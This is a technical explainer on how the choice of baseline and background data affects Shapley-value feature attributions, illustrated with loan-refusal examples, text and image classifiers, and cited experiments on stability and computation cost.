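Requiring a neutral output determines the total to be divided among the features, but not each feature's share. Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with a rule they call fairness, which sets every feature to the same percentile of its distribution. (If a feature lowers the output, its percentile is subtracted from 100, so the 70th becomes the 30th.) Suppose the debts in the lender's records are spread evenly between 0 and 6, and the late payments between 0 and 4. If both features are set a fraction p of the way through their ranges, the baseline is (6p, 4p) and its score is 6p × (2 + 4p).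 The score reaches 12 when p = 0.5, so the baseline is (3, 2), and late payments get all 6 points.

For a single-layer network, they prove that such a baseline exists if the features are continuous and the output responds to them continuously and monotonically. As p goes from 0 to 1, the output moves from its lowest value to its highest without jumping, so it must pass through the neutrality value.

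The rule gives a definite answer, but equal percentiles are a convention. It isn't obvious why an applicant with median debt and a median number of late payments is a fairer reference than one with less debt and more late payments. The procedure also becomes awkward for networks with hidden layers. Izzo and colleagues rewrite these as many single-layer networks and work backwards to find a separate baseline for each. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each requires 100 baselines, which the method uses at once, so a lender has no single reference person to describe to an applicant. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

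Another option is the nearest input that gets the other decision. Nair and colleagues describe this as the most favourable reference from the applicant's point of view, because it shows the smallest changes that would have led to approval. If debt and late payments come in whole units, the nearest approved applicant to (3, 4) is (2, 4), so debt, the only feature that differs, gets all 6 points.

However, which approved applicant is nearest depends on the units. If the lender records the applicant's debt as 300 instead of 3, reducing it to 200 is a move of 100 units, while going from four late payments to two is a move of only 2. The nearest approved applicant is now the one with two late payments, and using that baseline attributes all 6 points to late payments. Affine Scale Invariance guarantees that changing the units doesn't change the attributions for a given baseline, but the units can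 still affect which baseline the user picks. Standardizing the features removes the dependence on units, though the user still has to choose a distance measure.

Nair and colleagues raise two practical objections to using the nearest input as the baseline. The model's decision boundary is an estimate from data, so its position is uncertain. The baseline also differs between declined applicants, which may be hard to explain to those who compare their letters.

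A model whose output jumps, such as a decision tree, causes a further problem. Two applicants on either side of a split can be almost identical, but the gap between their outputs does not shrink as they become more alike. For example, if a tree splits at a debt of 2.5, the nearest approved neighbour of an applicant who owes 2.51 may owe 2.49. The whole gap in output would then be attributed to a difference in debt of 0.02. Nair and colleagues argue that lenders cannot sensibly explain such a decision rule, and they recommend models that vary continuously.

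### Holding some features fixed

Applicants can reduce their debt more easily than they can undo a late payment. Nair and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the distance to the decision boundary using only the features an applicant can change. The baseline keeps all other features at their values in the input being explained.

In the loan example, the late payments have already happened, so the baseline keeps all four. The nearest approved applicant is again (2, 4), and late payments get an attribution of zero because the applicant and the baseline have the same number of them. The late payments still hurt the applicant, who would have scored only 6 and easily passed without them.

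A baseline that shares features with the input works well if the user wants to compare like with like. For example, a doctor who already knows that age raises risk may want to know why one 70-year-old patient's predicted risk is higher than another's. Such a baseline works badly if a shared feature might be the main reason for the output. A lender that declined someone because of their short credit history cannot explain that decision using a baseline with an equally short history.

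### Images, text and physical data

For a photograph, an all-zeros baseline is usually a black image. Every black pixel then gets zero attribution, even if the model has to recognize a black cat. With a grey baseline, grey pixels get zero attribution instead. A blurred copy avoids favouring one colour, since each pixel's baseline value is roughly the average of its surroundings. The attributions then show which details matter, and smooth areas such as a clear sky get almost no attribution because blurring barely changes them.

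Words have no natural zero value to use as a baseline. The user can delete a word or replace it with a padding token, which normally fills unused space at the end of a text, or a mask token, which stands for a hidden word in the training of some language models. A classifier built from one of those models may not have been trained on mask tokens since. The user can also substitute real words, which keeps the sentence readable but may add new evidence.

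*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of a film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which a classifier correctly labels as negative. The classifier gives one of the hybrids, "plot is fun but brief", a 3 percent probability of being negative. Replacing "plot" with "practice" raises that probability to 51 percent. In this comparison, "plot" seems to make the review much more positive, but only because "practice" is such an odd word there.

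Lu concludes that a replacement word should be uninformative, meaning that seeing it alone leaves the probability of each label at its overall rate. The neutral baseline of Izzo and colleagues is similar, but it requires a neutral output for the whole input rather than neutrality of each word by itself. The two conditions can conflict because several individually neutral words can form a sentence that the classifier labels with confidence.

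In physical simulations, a zero baseline may change the system being simulated. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explain networks that predict how heat spreads or fluids flow, treating each cell of the input grid as a feature. In a heat simulation, setting a cell to zero just means that it contains no heat. But in a simulation of water moving through porous ground, setting a cell of the input permeability map to zero makes it impermeable and blocks the flow. They recommend a mean baseline for quantities such as permeability and density, for which zero isn't a valid value, and near boundaries where a zero would contradict the physical conditions.

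Some kinds of data let the user remove a feature altogether. For a molecule represented as a network of atoms, the user can either replace an atom's properties with baseline values or delete the atom. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) treats this choice, like the choice of baseline, as part of defining the game to which the Shapley formula applies.

### What experiments have compared

Experiments can't identify a baseline that is right for every purpose, because changing the baseline changes the comparison. Researchers have instead tested whether the resulting attributions rank features well by some other measure, or whether a program can calculate them accurately.

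In one of the earlier studies, Izzo and colleagues compared the neutral baseline with zeros, the mean, the furthest data row and an average over sampled rows. They used 100 artificial datasets with five independent features each, and data on 29,351 credit-card clients with 23 features. In one test, they removed the top-ranked features and measured how far the model's output was from 50 percent. The neutral baseline was the only one for which this distance shrank steadily to zero on both kinds of data. This is weak evidence in its favour, because they had chosen the neutral baseline so that the model's output for it would be 50 percent.

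Izzo and colleagues' other test didn't have this built-in advantage. They replaced the highest-ranked features in each row with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much worse it performed. Sampled rows did best on the artificial data, followed by zeros and the neutral baseline. The neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data, where they used only a small sample to keep the retraining manageable. They conclude that the neutral baseline and sampled rows rank features about equally well. The main reason to choose the neutral baseline is therefore to make a comparison with the decision threshold.

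For text, Lu tested two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on five datasets, including film reviews, logical inference questions and commands to a voice assistant. Lu replaced words either with random words from the dataset or with a language model's suggestions based on the remaining words. Lu also tried a version of each method that gives less weight to replacements that are informative about the label. With BERT, reweighting improved both methods, and the reweighted random words gave the best rankings. Plain random words beat the language model's suggestions on three of the five datasets.

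The reweighting can give credit to a word that doesn't affect the output, and these tests don't measure that error. It multiplies the output for the hybrid without the word by a number between 0 and 1, and leaves the output for the hybrid with the word unchanged. Suppose both outputs are 0.8, so the word makes no difference. If the model, given only the replacement word, predicts one of two labels with 90 percent confidence, the multiplier is 0.47, and the word gets a credit of 0.8 − 0.47 × 0.8 = 0.42 instead of zero. The attributions no longer add up to the difference between two outputs, so they are not Shapley attributions of that difference, though they may be useful for ranking words.

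Lu's tests also depend on a baseline. They measure how much the predicted probability falls when the top-ranked words are replaced with padding tokens. A ranking can do well because it suits padding tokens, and a different ranking might do better with another replacement. Separately, one researcher ranked the words in a small sample of reviews and commands by hand. For BERT on film reviews, reweighting raised the average correlation between the hand rankings and the random-word rankings from 0.10 to 0.23. On the voice commands, it made almost no difference for random words and lowered the correlation for the language model's suggestions. All of these correlations are weak, but people's ideas about which words matter may not reflect how the classifier works.

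The study by Stiller and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of single baselines. They trained a network to estimate Shapley attributions quickly, once with a baseline of zero and once with each input's own mean. They did this for two physical systems, water flowing through porous ground and a substance that spreads through a material while sticking to it. They tested the estimates by scoring how well the attributions of the cells at their explained values predicted the model's output on random hybrids, with 1 as a perfect score.

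With 1,024 cells, the median score for the porous ground was 0.95 with a baseline of zeros and 0.99 with the mean as the baseline. For the spreading substance, it was 0.99 with zeros and 0.92 with the mean. Stiller and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline makes no meaningful difference to this measure.

The attributions themselves, however, differed so much that a cell's importance with one baseline was almost no help in predicting its importance with the other. Stiller and colleagues calculated reference attributions with 300,000 model evaluations each and compared the results for the two baselines cell by cell. The median correlation was −0.24 for the porous ground and −0.02 for the spreading substance.

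Calculation errors are unlikely to explain this disagreement, because Integrated Gradients, which works in a completely different way, had a median correlation of at least 0.95 with the reference attributions for each system and baseline. The attributions differ because the baseline changes where water can flow. With a baseline of zeros, absent cells block the water, so the credit goes to the few cells around the point of interest that let water reach it. With the mean as the baseline, water can flow everywhere, so cells across the whole map contribute.

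An accurate estimate of Shapley values does not make an explanation robust to the choice of baseline. The loan applicant's attributions against baselines A and B are both exact, yet they differ for debt. Heidari and Rabusseau's estimates for molecules had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with the exact Shapley values after as few as 50 model evaluations. This shows that their method is accurate for the mean baseline they chose, but it doesn't show whether the mean was the right choice.

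### Reasons for a credit refusal

The choice of baseline has the most direct legal significance in lending. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers adverse actions, which include refusing an application, refusing to raise a credit limit and worsening the terms of an existing account. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the lender must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant they have a right to obtain them. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored.

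The regulation allows different references. Its Official Interpretations describe several ways to select reasons, including comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants. For a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, a factor's attribution is how far the applicant's points fall below the average for people who narrowly passed. Baseline Shapley extends this comparison to models with interactions, though Sudjianto and Burakov note that neither the regulation nor the interpretations specifically address grouped Shapley attributions.

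Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed using Baseline Shapley for this purpose in 2022. They demonstrated it with a neural network trained on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers. The network predicts the probability of default from ten features, and the lender declines applicants whose predicted probability exceeds 25 percent. For illustration, they set every feature of the reference applicant to its 75th percentile, which gave a default probability of 1.6 percent.

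One declined applicant had a default probability of 29.4 percent. The gap between the applicant's output and the reference's was 3.24 in log-odds. Baseline Shapley attributed 1.93 of this (about 60 percent) to the length of the applicant's credit history and 1.01 (31 percent) to the number of credit inquiries in the past year. It attributed exactly zero to three features about overdue accounts because neither the applicant nor the reference had any.

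Because the reference was an excellent applicant, most of the gap had nothing to do with the refusal. The 25 percent cut-off corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and the applicant's log-odds were −0.88, so only 0.22 of the 3.24 gap, about 7 percent, lay between the applicant and the cut-off. The rest lay between the reference and an applicant who would barely have passed. The same two features might still have come first with a reference near the cut-off, but the calculation doesn't show that.

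Another applicant, with a default probability of 86 percent, had four accounts at least 30 days overdue. With each feature treated separately, the three overdue-account features got 31, 29 and 17 percent of the gap, and credit history got 27 percent. Nair and colleagues then combined features that measure much the same thing into five groups. Overdue accounts now got 76 percent and credit history got 30 percent, which gives the applicant a much clearer main reason. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the applicant's balances had a negative attribution.)

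In an October 2026 study, Sudjianto and Burakov used references much closer to the cut-off. They simulated credit records with known default risks, trained an ensemble of decision trees on them and declined the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. The references were applicants who narrowly passed, with log-odds at most 0.3 below the cut-off. They explained 400 refusals in each of five repetitions.

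It groups the fields into six blocks:

- revolving credit: limit, balance and utilization
- delinquency: accounts 30, 60 and 90 days overdue, and the time since the last delinquency
- file age: the ages of the oldest account and of the average account
- credit seeking: recent inquiries and new accounts
- instalment loans: original amount, balance and the fraction still outstanding
- public record: whether the person has one

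Sudjianto and Burakov compare each declined applicant with 50 references and average the attributions. They choose the references in two ways. The score-band policy draws them at random from everyone who narrowly passed. The proximity policy takes the 50 who most resemble the applicant, measured by how often the two records fall in the same leaf of the model's trees.

Switching from the score-band policy to the proximity policy changed the leading reason for 32 percent of the declined applicants. The most common change, for 11 percent of applicants, was from delinquency to revolving credit, and 5 percent changed in the opposite direction. The overall proportions changed much less. Delinquency fell from 57 to 51 percent of leading reasons, and revolving credit rose from 26 to 33 percent. A lender who monitored only these proportions would miss most of the changes in individual letters.

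Errors in the model mattered far less. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the references fixed and replaced the trained model with the true risk formula, the leading reason stayed the same for 93 percent of applicants. Training the model with two other popular programs changed the leading reason for 3 to 6 percent. Changing the program had a larger effect on who counted as a reference, since 13 to 22 percent of the original score-band references would have failed under the new models. A lender that retrains its model therefore has to select its references again.

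One applicant shows how the leading reason can change. This person had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of a credit limit of about $31,000. Attributions are in log-odds:

| | Score-band references | Proximity references |
|---|---|---|
| References with an account 30 or more days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| References' average utilization | 53% | 27% |
| **Delinquency** | +1.87 | +0.61 |
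| **Revolving credit** | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| **File age** | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| **Other three blocks** | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| **Total gap** | 1.76 | 1.75 |

On average, the score-band references used the same share of their credit as the applicant, so revolving credit received almost no attribution and delinquency received the most. The proximity references all had overdue accounts, which cancelled out much of the applicant's delinquency and made the difference in utilization more prominent. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. The simulation also let them calculate how much each block actually added to the applicant's risk of default, given the rest of the record. Delinquency and revolving credit both added substantially, so neither reason is false.

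For a refusal letter, the score-band policy seems easier to defend because it compares every applicant with the same group and resembles one of the methods in the Official Interpretations. The proximity policy selects references who share the applicant's most distinctive problems, which reduces the attributions for those problems. The proximity policy is more informative for an applicant who already knows about the overdue account and wonders why others with overdue accounts got credit.

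The score-band result in the table also has a weakness. File age has the second-largest attribution, so a letter with two reasons would tell someone whose oldest account is more than 24 years old that the length of their credit history counted against them. This happens because Sudjianto and Burakov built an interaction into their model that lowers the predicted risk for people with high utilization if their files are young. Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should rule out such reversals wherever experts know whether a feature should raise or lower risk. If predicted risk never rose with file age, file age could not have a positive attribution against references with younger files.

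Even a well-chosen reference isn't enough to determine the exact wording of a reason. A large attribution for the revolving credit block could reflect high utilization, a high balance or a low limit, and the block's total doesn't distinguish between them. The lender has to compare the actual fields before it writes the letter. Here the applicant's balance was about twice the proximity references' average while the limits were similar, which points to utilization.

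The 32 percent figure comes from simulated applicants, and real credit records may give a higher or lower one. The reason probably changes most often for applicants with two serious problems of similar size, because a modest change in the references can then change which problem ranks first. A lender can check for this by explaining the same refusals with both kinds of reference before adopting either.

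## Averaging over many baselines

Sudjianto and Burakov compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, because no single member of that group was an obviously better choice than the others. Averaging suits cases like this, where the user knows what kind of input to compare with but has no good reason to prefer a particular example. It is unnecessary when there is a compelling reason to use one reference. For example, a doctor explaining why a patient's predicted risk has risen since last month only needs last month's record as the baseline.

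Photographs rarely have a compelling reference. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* compares two explanations of a network that classifies small photographs, one with an all-black baseline and one averaged over 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels got very little attribution with the black baseline, even where they looked important, but a large share with the random images, because a dark pixel seldom matches the same pixel in all 1,000 baselines.

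### What the average means

A feature's average attribution is what the user should expect when comparing the input with a randomly chosen member of the background set, which is also the quantity that interventional SHAP estimates. It describes the group as a whole and may not be close to the attribution for any single member, as the loan example illustrates:

| Compared with | Score or mean score | Total to divide | Debt | Late payments |
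|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A, (1, 1) | 3 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Baseline B, (5, 3) | 25 | −7 | −11 | 4 |
| A and B, attributions averaged | 14 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| The mean applicant, (3, 2) | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The model multiplies debt by late payments, so the difference between the last two rows depends on the covariance of the two features, which measures how much they rise together. The covariance here is 2, so the averaged attributions add up to 2 points less, with each feature's attribution 1 point lower. If debt and late payments were uncorrelated in the background set, the two rows would be identical for this model.

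### Effects that cancel out

Debt's attribution is 9 against A and −11 against B, in both cases larger in size than the attribution for late payments. The two nearly cancel, averaging −1, because A owes less than the applicant and B owes more. A lender who saw only the averages would name late payments as the main factor and might not mention debt.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found the same problem in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features. They explained a prediction of 210 rentals by comparing it with the whole dataset. Temperature got an average attribution of 47 rentals and the hour of the day only 3. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others.

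Merrick and Taly therefore propose keeping the single-baseline attributions and examining their distribution before reporting a mean. A graph, the variance or the interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the values) is enough to reveal a case like the bicycle model. The user can also present a few representative comparisons, or group references that give similar attributions. Merrick and Taly form these groups with k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups, each centered on its own mean.

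They tried this on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave one well-educated person a probability of only about 6 percent. The table gives the mean attributions for four of the five features, first over all references and then within each group:

| References | Share of references | Mean output | Education | Marital status | Capital gain | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
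| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 | −0.04 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Education has almost no effect on average, but it raises the output by 0.08 relative to group 4 and lowers it by 0.47 relative to group 5. More than half of the references are in group 2. The model gives them about the same output as the explained person, so they contribute almost nothing and pull the averages toward zero. Capital gain matters only relative to group 3, a small group with outputs close to 1.

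The groups are harder to explain to someone else. The algorithm forms them from the attributions, so group 5 is roughly "people compared with whom this person's education is a large disadvantage", which isn't a familiar category. The user also has to choose the number of groups. Clustering therefore seems more useful for helping an analyst check whether a mean is misleading than for explaining a decision in a letter to an applicant.

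### Narrower reference groups

Another option is to choose a narrower group of baselines before calculating anything. Merrick and Taly give the example of a program that marks a student's work B+. To explain the mark, they would compare the work with submissions that got the next mark up, A−, rather than with all submissions.

They also explained why a LendingClub model rejected a borrower with a high income. The model's predicted default risk for this borrower was 0.28, and the cut-off accepted only 15 percent of applications. An average over all applications therefore mostly compares the borrower with other people the model would reject. Restricting the references to accepted applications changed the attributions as follows:

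| References | Mean output | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The main reason is the same in both rows, so a letter that gives a single reason would not change. A letter that gives three or four reasons would change, because three features that seemed irrelevant now have attributions of 2 or 3 percentage points.

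In a medical example from *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, a network predicts whether a 74-year-old man will die within 15 years. When he is compared with the general population, his age and sex have large attributions. When he is compared with other older men, his sex has no attribution, his age has a smaller one, and his physical activity has a much larger one, because he is active and older men are on average less active than the general population.

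The paper suggests forming such groups by clustering people on important features they cannot change, such as age and sex, and then using the group closest to the person. It reports that attributions did better with older men as the baseline than with the general population in a test that removes the top-ranked features. However, the test replaced the removed values with the average for older men, which favours attributions calculated against that group.

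When the background set is a narrow group, the features that define the group get little or no attribution, as happens with a single baseline that shares features with the explained input. Someone checking whether a model relies too heavily on age should therefore compare with people of all ages. A selectively chosen background set can mislead an auditor, so the auditor needs to know who chose the rows and by what rule.

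### Choosing the rows

The choice of background population comes before the number of rows, because a larger sample doesn't make up for drawing from the wrong group. The training data are a convenient source, but they may not match the population the question is about. If a lender trained its default-risk model on a sample with extra defaulters, the model's mean output over that sample would be too high for a comparison with ordinary applicants. Recent applications would be a better source of background rows.

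If the group is small enough, the user can include every member, which removes sampling error. Otherwise the simplest method is to draw whole rows at random. It also helps to use the same rows to explain every output, since two identical applicants could otherwise get different explanations just because the program drew different references for them.

The number of rows depends on how much the single-baseline attributions vary. Merrick and Taly point out that the averaged attribution is an ordinary sample mean, so its 95 percent confidence interval is

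mean ± 1.96 × s / √N,

where N is the number of baselines and s is the standard deviation of the single-baseline attributions. This requires no extra runs of the model. It also covers the error from sampling feature orders, if the program draws new orders for each baseline.

Suppose the lender draws 100 references, of whom 50 are like baseline A and 50 are like baseline B:

| | Mean attribution | Standard deviation | 95% interval with 100 rows | Rows needed for an interval of ±0.5 |
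|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −1 | 10 | −3 to 1 | about 1,540 |
| Late payments | 5 | 1 | 4.8 to 5.2 | about 16 |

With 100 rows, the lender knows the average attribution for late payments precisely but can't tell whether the average for debt is positive or negative. The right background size therefore depends on the feature and the model. Adding rows also doesn't stop positive and negative attributions from cancelling in the average. With 1,540 rows, the lender would know that the average for debt is close to −1, but debt would still have an attribution of 9 or −11 in every individual comparison. A reader therefore needs both the interval, which shows how precise the mean is, and the standard deviation, which shows how much the comparisons differ.

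In the bicycle example, the hour of the day had an average attribution of −10 over 100 references, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The second interval is a tenth as wide, which takes about 100 times as many references.

To rank features, the user needs to know the uncertainty in the difference between two attributions. The user can subtract one feature's attribution from the other's for each baseline and apply the same formula to the differences. If the resulting interval includes zero, the data don't support ranking one feature above the other.

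The SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 rows as a rule of thumb, according to *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), which uses SHAP to study unwanted background signal in an ultraviolet camera on the Hubble Space Telescope. The researchers used 250 rows and found that using more did not make the results more reliable.

A medical study suggests that this range can still leave a lot of variation. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, used records of 44,918 hospital admissions that involved intensive care. They trained a small neural network on 70 percent of the records to predict whether the patient would die, and explained its predictions for the other 13,476. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random background sets and calculated the attributions with each set.

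Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the attributions by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. The expected factor under independent sampling is about 10. The rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues ranked the 21 features by their total absolute attribution over all the explained admissions, divided each ranking into quarters and compared the rankings in pairs. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the score for which features were in each quarter rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and the score for their exact order rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The middle of the ranking was less stable than the top and bottom.

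These rankings combine thousands of patients, so a ranking for one patient may well be less stable. The study also covers only one dataset and one network. Yuan and colleagues recommend choosing a size by timing a trial run with 100 rows and scaling up, since computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows. The trial run can also supply the standard deviations for the interval formula.

### Repeated runs for the same person

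Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied how much individual explanations change between runs of the same program. They trained five types of model on each of four datasets (two on credit risk, one on income and one on diabetes): a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a larger neural network designed for tables. They explained each test case five times, using 100 background rows and a different random seed each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs.

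They measured disagreement in both the size and the order of the attributions. For size, they used the distance between two sets of attributions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For order, they used two measures: whether the same three features have the largest attributions, and how similar the full rankings are, with more weight on the top. They set a threshold for each measure based on how much disagreement random variation would produce.

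With randomly drawn rows, FT-Transformer gave the highest rates of change in the top three features:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

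By the size measure, the share of pairs over the threshold rounded to 0 percent for every dataset and model. The threshold is generous, which makes this result less reassuring. For Give Me Some Credit, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, while the explanations from random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those calculated with all the training rows. The top-three measure is stricter, since replacing a single feature counts as a change. The results suggest that the attributions changed very little, but many features had such similar attributions that small changes altered their order.

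Whether this matters depends on what the attributions are for. An analyst inspecting a model can treat two features with attributions of 0.021 and 0.019 as equal. But a lender has to name particular reasons in a refusal letter, and on Give Me Some Credit the main reason would differ between two runs more than 40 percent of the time.

Explanations could vary between runs even when the prediction was confident. In one German Credit case, FT-Transformer gave an applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk, but no two of the five runs agreed on the top three features. The applicant's savings ranked from first to fourth, and the number of existing loans from second to eleventh. Hwang and colleagues present this as an unusually unstable case. For the median German Credit applicant, three features each ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

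For the three datasets with ten or fewer features, the program could evaluate every coalition, so the choice of rows should account for nearly all of the variation between runs. On German Credit it could only sample the coalitions, which adds some variation. When Hwang and colleagues used all 790 training rows there, 9 to 13 percent of pairs still had a different top three with the two neural networks. On Diabetes, using every training row reduced the figure to about zero. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced it from 49 to 19 percent for FT-Transformer.

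Hwang and colleagues also retrained the models with different seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than drawing new background rows did, but on the two large ones it changed them less. A lender that has little data and retrains its model often therefore can't stabilize its explanations just by using a larger background set.

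One recommendation is to run the program several times and report each feature's median attribution, its range and how often it ranks in the top three. If the program returns only averages, there is no easier way to see the variation. If it returns the attributions for each baseline, pooling them across runs seems better. Five runs with 100 baselines each take about as much computation as one run with 500, but the larger run has less than half the sampling error of each smaller run. The confidence interval formula then gives the remaining uncertainty.

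### Summarizing the data with fewer rows

Many users reduce computation by replacing the background data with k-means cluster centres. The centres hardly change from run to run, so the explanations are stable. But the explanations can differ consistently from those the full data would give, for the same reason that using the mean applicant as the baseline gives different attributions from using A and B.

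For example, if the background data consist of A and B and the user asks for one cluster, its centre is always (3, 2) and the attributions are always 0 and 6. Picking A or B at random gives either 9 and 6 or −11 and 4. These attributions vary far more, but they average to the correct answer of −1 and 5, which the cluster centre never gives. The difference shrinks with more clusters because each centre represents a smaller and more uniform group.

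Hwang and colleagues found that the difference was still large with 100 clusters. On Give Me Some Credit, the explanations from cluster centres were roughly three to eight times as far from the full-data explanations as those from random rows. With cluster centres, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 78 to 90 percent of comparisons. For the decision tree, they differed in 89 percent of comparisons with cluster centres and 6 percent with random rows. The figures for the neural networks are less certain, because some of their sampled and full-data runs did not produce exactly the same model outputs.

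Explanations from cluster centres are correct if the user wants to compare with 100 typical profiles. However, a cluster centre may not match any real row, because the program sets each of its features separately. Readers will assume the result refers to actual customers unless the user describes it as a comparison with summary profiles.

Kernel thinning selects a small set of real rows whose averages closely match those of the full data. *Kernel Thinning* (Dwivedi and Mackey, 2021) shows that the method can reduce n points to about √n with a comparable worst-case error. For example, it can replace 10,000 rows with 100, while a random sample of 100 would typically have about ten times the error of the full 10,000. The guarantee applies to averages of a class of functions determined by the user's choice of kernel, a measure of similarity between rows. With the usual kernels, these functions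 are continuous, so the guarantee doesn't cover the output of a decision tree.

*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) applies kernel thinning to background sets and reports more accurate explanations with less variance than random sampling. Hwang and colleagues found a smaller benefit. On Give Me Some Credit with FT-Transformer, thinning reduced the share of pairs with a different leading feature from 42.9 to 32.0 percent. It did not help on German Credit or Diabetes. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, thinning did worse than random sampling: the top three features differed from those for the full data in 16 percent of comparisons with thinned rows, against 6 percent with random rows. Jumps in the tree's output may explain this, though the experiment didn't test it.

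Thinning is probably worth trying when each model run takes a lot of compute and the model's output varies smoothly. However, the simple formula for the confidence interval no longer applies, because it assumes that the rows are independent random draws. The user would have to check the result against a larger sample for at least a few cases.

### What the intervals leave out

An interval based on the spread between baselines treats the model as fixed. It shows how precisely the lender knows the average attribution for this model, but not whether another model trained on similar data would give the same average.

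*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) addresses part of this second question. Each leaf of a decision tree holds a probability estimated from the training rows that reached it, and the estimate is poor when there are few rows. The paper calculates how far the SHAP values could move if a few more rows, with unknown features and outcomes, were added. For example, if 3 of the 10 borrowers in a leaf defaulted, two extra borrowers could put the default rate anywhere from 3 in 12 to 5 in 12. The tree's structure stays fixed, so the ranges don't account for new data changing the splits.

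In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) construct confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a population, measured by the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value. They estimate importance in the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which the trained model only approximates. Inserting the model's predictions directly into the formula would carry the model's errors into the estimate, so they add correction terms that remove most of this bias.

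Their method can't provide an interval for one applicant's attributions. It also assumes, roughly, that every hybrid input is a record that could really occur, which is often false for lenders' data. The guarantee fails if the data includes even one pair of fields like age and life stage, because a hybrid can combine their values in impossible ways.

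## Computing the attributions

With n features, the Shapley formula requires the model's output on 2ⁿ hybrid inputs for each baseline, which is 1,024 outputs for ten features and about 1.07 billion for thirty. A model that scores a million records per second would take a millisecond for ten features, 18 minutes for thirty and 36 years for fifty. Averaging over 100 baselines multiplies these times by 100, so explaining one applicant with thirty features would take about 30 hours.

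The right procedure depends on the number of features and the type of model. Decision trees and some other models with a simple structure have fast exact algorithms, so users of these models can skip the sampling methods. For any other model, the simplest procedure is a sensible one to try first.

### Evaluating every hybrid input

Exact enumeration leaves no sampling error to worry about, so it is the best choice whenever the user can afford it. The program builds all the hybrid inputs, runs the model on them in one batch and stores the outputs. Every feature then uses the same outputs with different signs. An output counts positively for the features in the coalition and negatively for the others. In the loan example without the region code, the four scores are 3, 9, 6 and 18, and the attributions are

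- debt: (9 + 18 − 3 − 6) / 2 = 9
- late payments: (6 + 18 − 3 − 9) / 2 = 6

The region code can be left out without changing the other attributions. Laberge and Pequignot (2022) prove in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* that this holds for any feature whose switch never changes the output, which includes features the model ignores and features with the same value in the baseline and the explained input. The number of hybrid inputs therefore depends on how many features differ, which may be far fewer than the total. Explaining an applicant who differs from the baseline in 12 of 30 fields takes 4,096 hybrid inputs instead of about a billion.

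Grouping fields reduces the number of model evaluations further. The six blocks of credit fields in Sudjianto and Burakov's study give 64 hybrid inputs per reference applicant, or 3,200 for 50 references. Grouping also changes the attributions, so it suits fields that belong together anyway but is a poor way to save time when readers need to see the fields separately.

The practical limit is around 20 features. Computing attributions for 20 features requires about a million outputs per baseline, which takes one second with the fast model above but almost three hours with a model that handles 100 records per second.

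### Random feature orders

Beyond that limit, the user can sample feature orders at random instead of using all n! of them. A feature's estimated attribution is the average change in output, over the sampled orders, when that feature switches to its explained value.

The estimate is correct on average, and after M orders its standard error is s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the feature's credits across orders. Each order requires n − 1 new model outputs, because all orders share the outputs at the baseline and the explained input.

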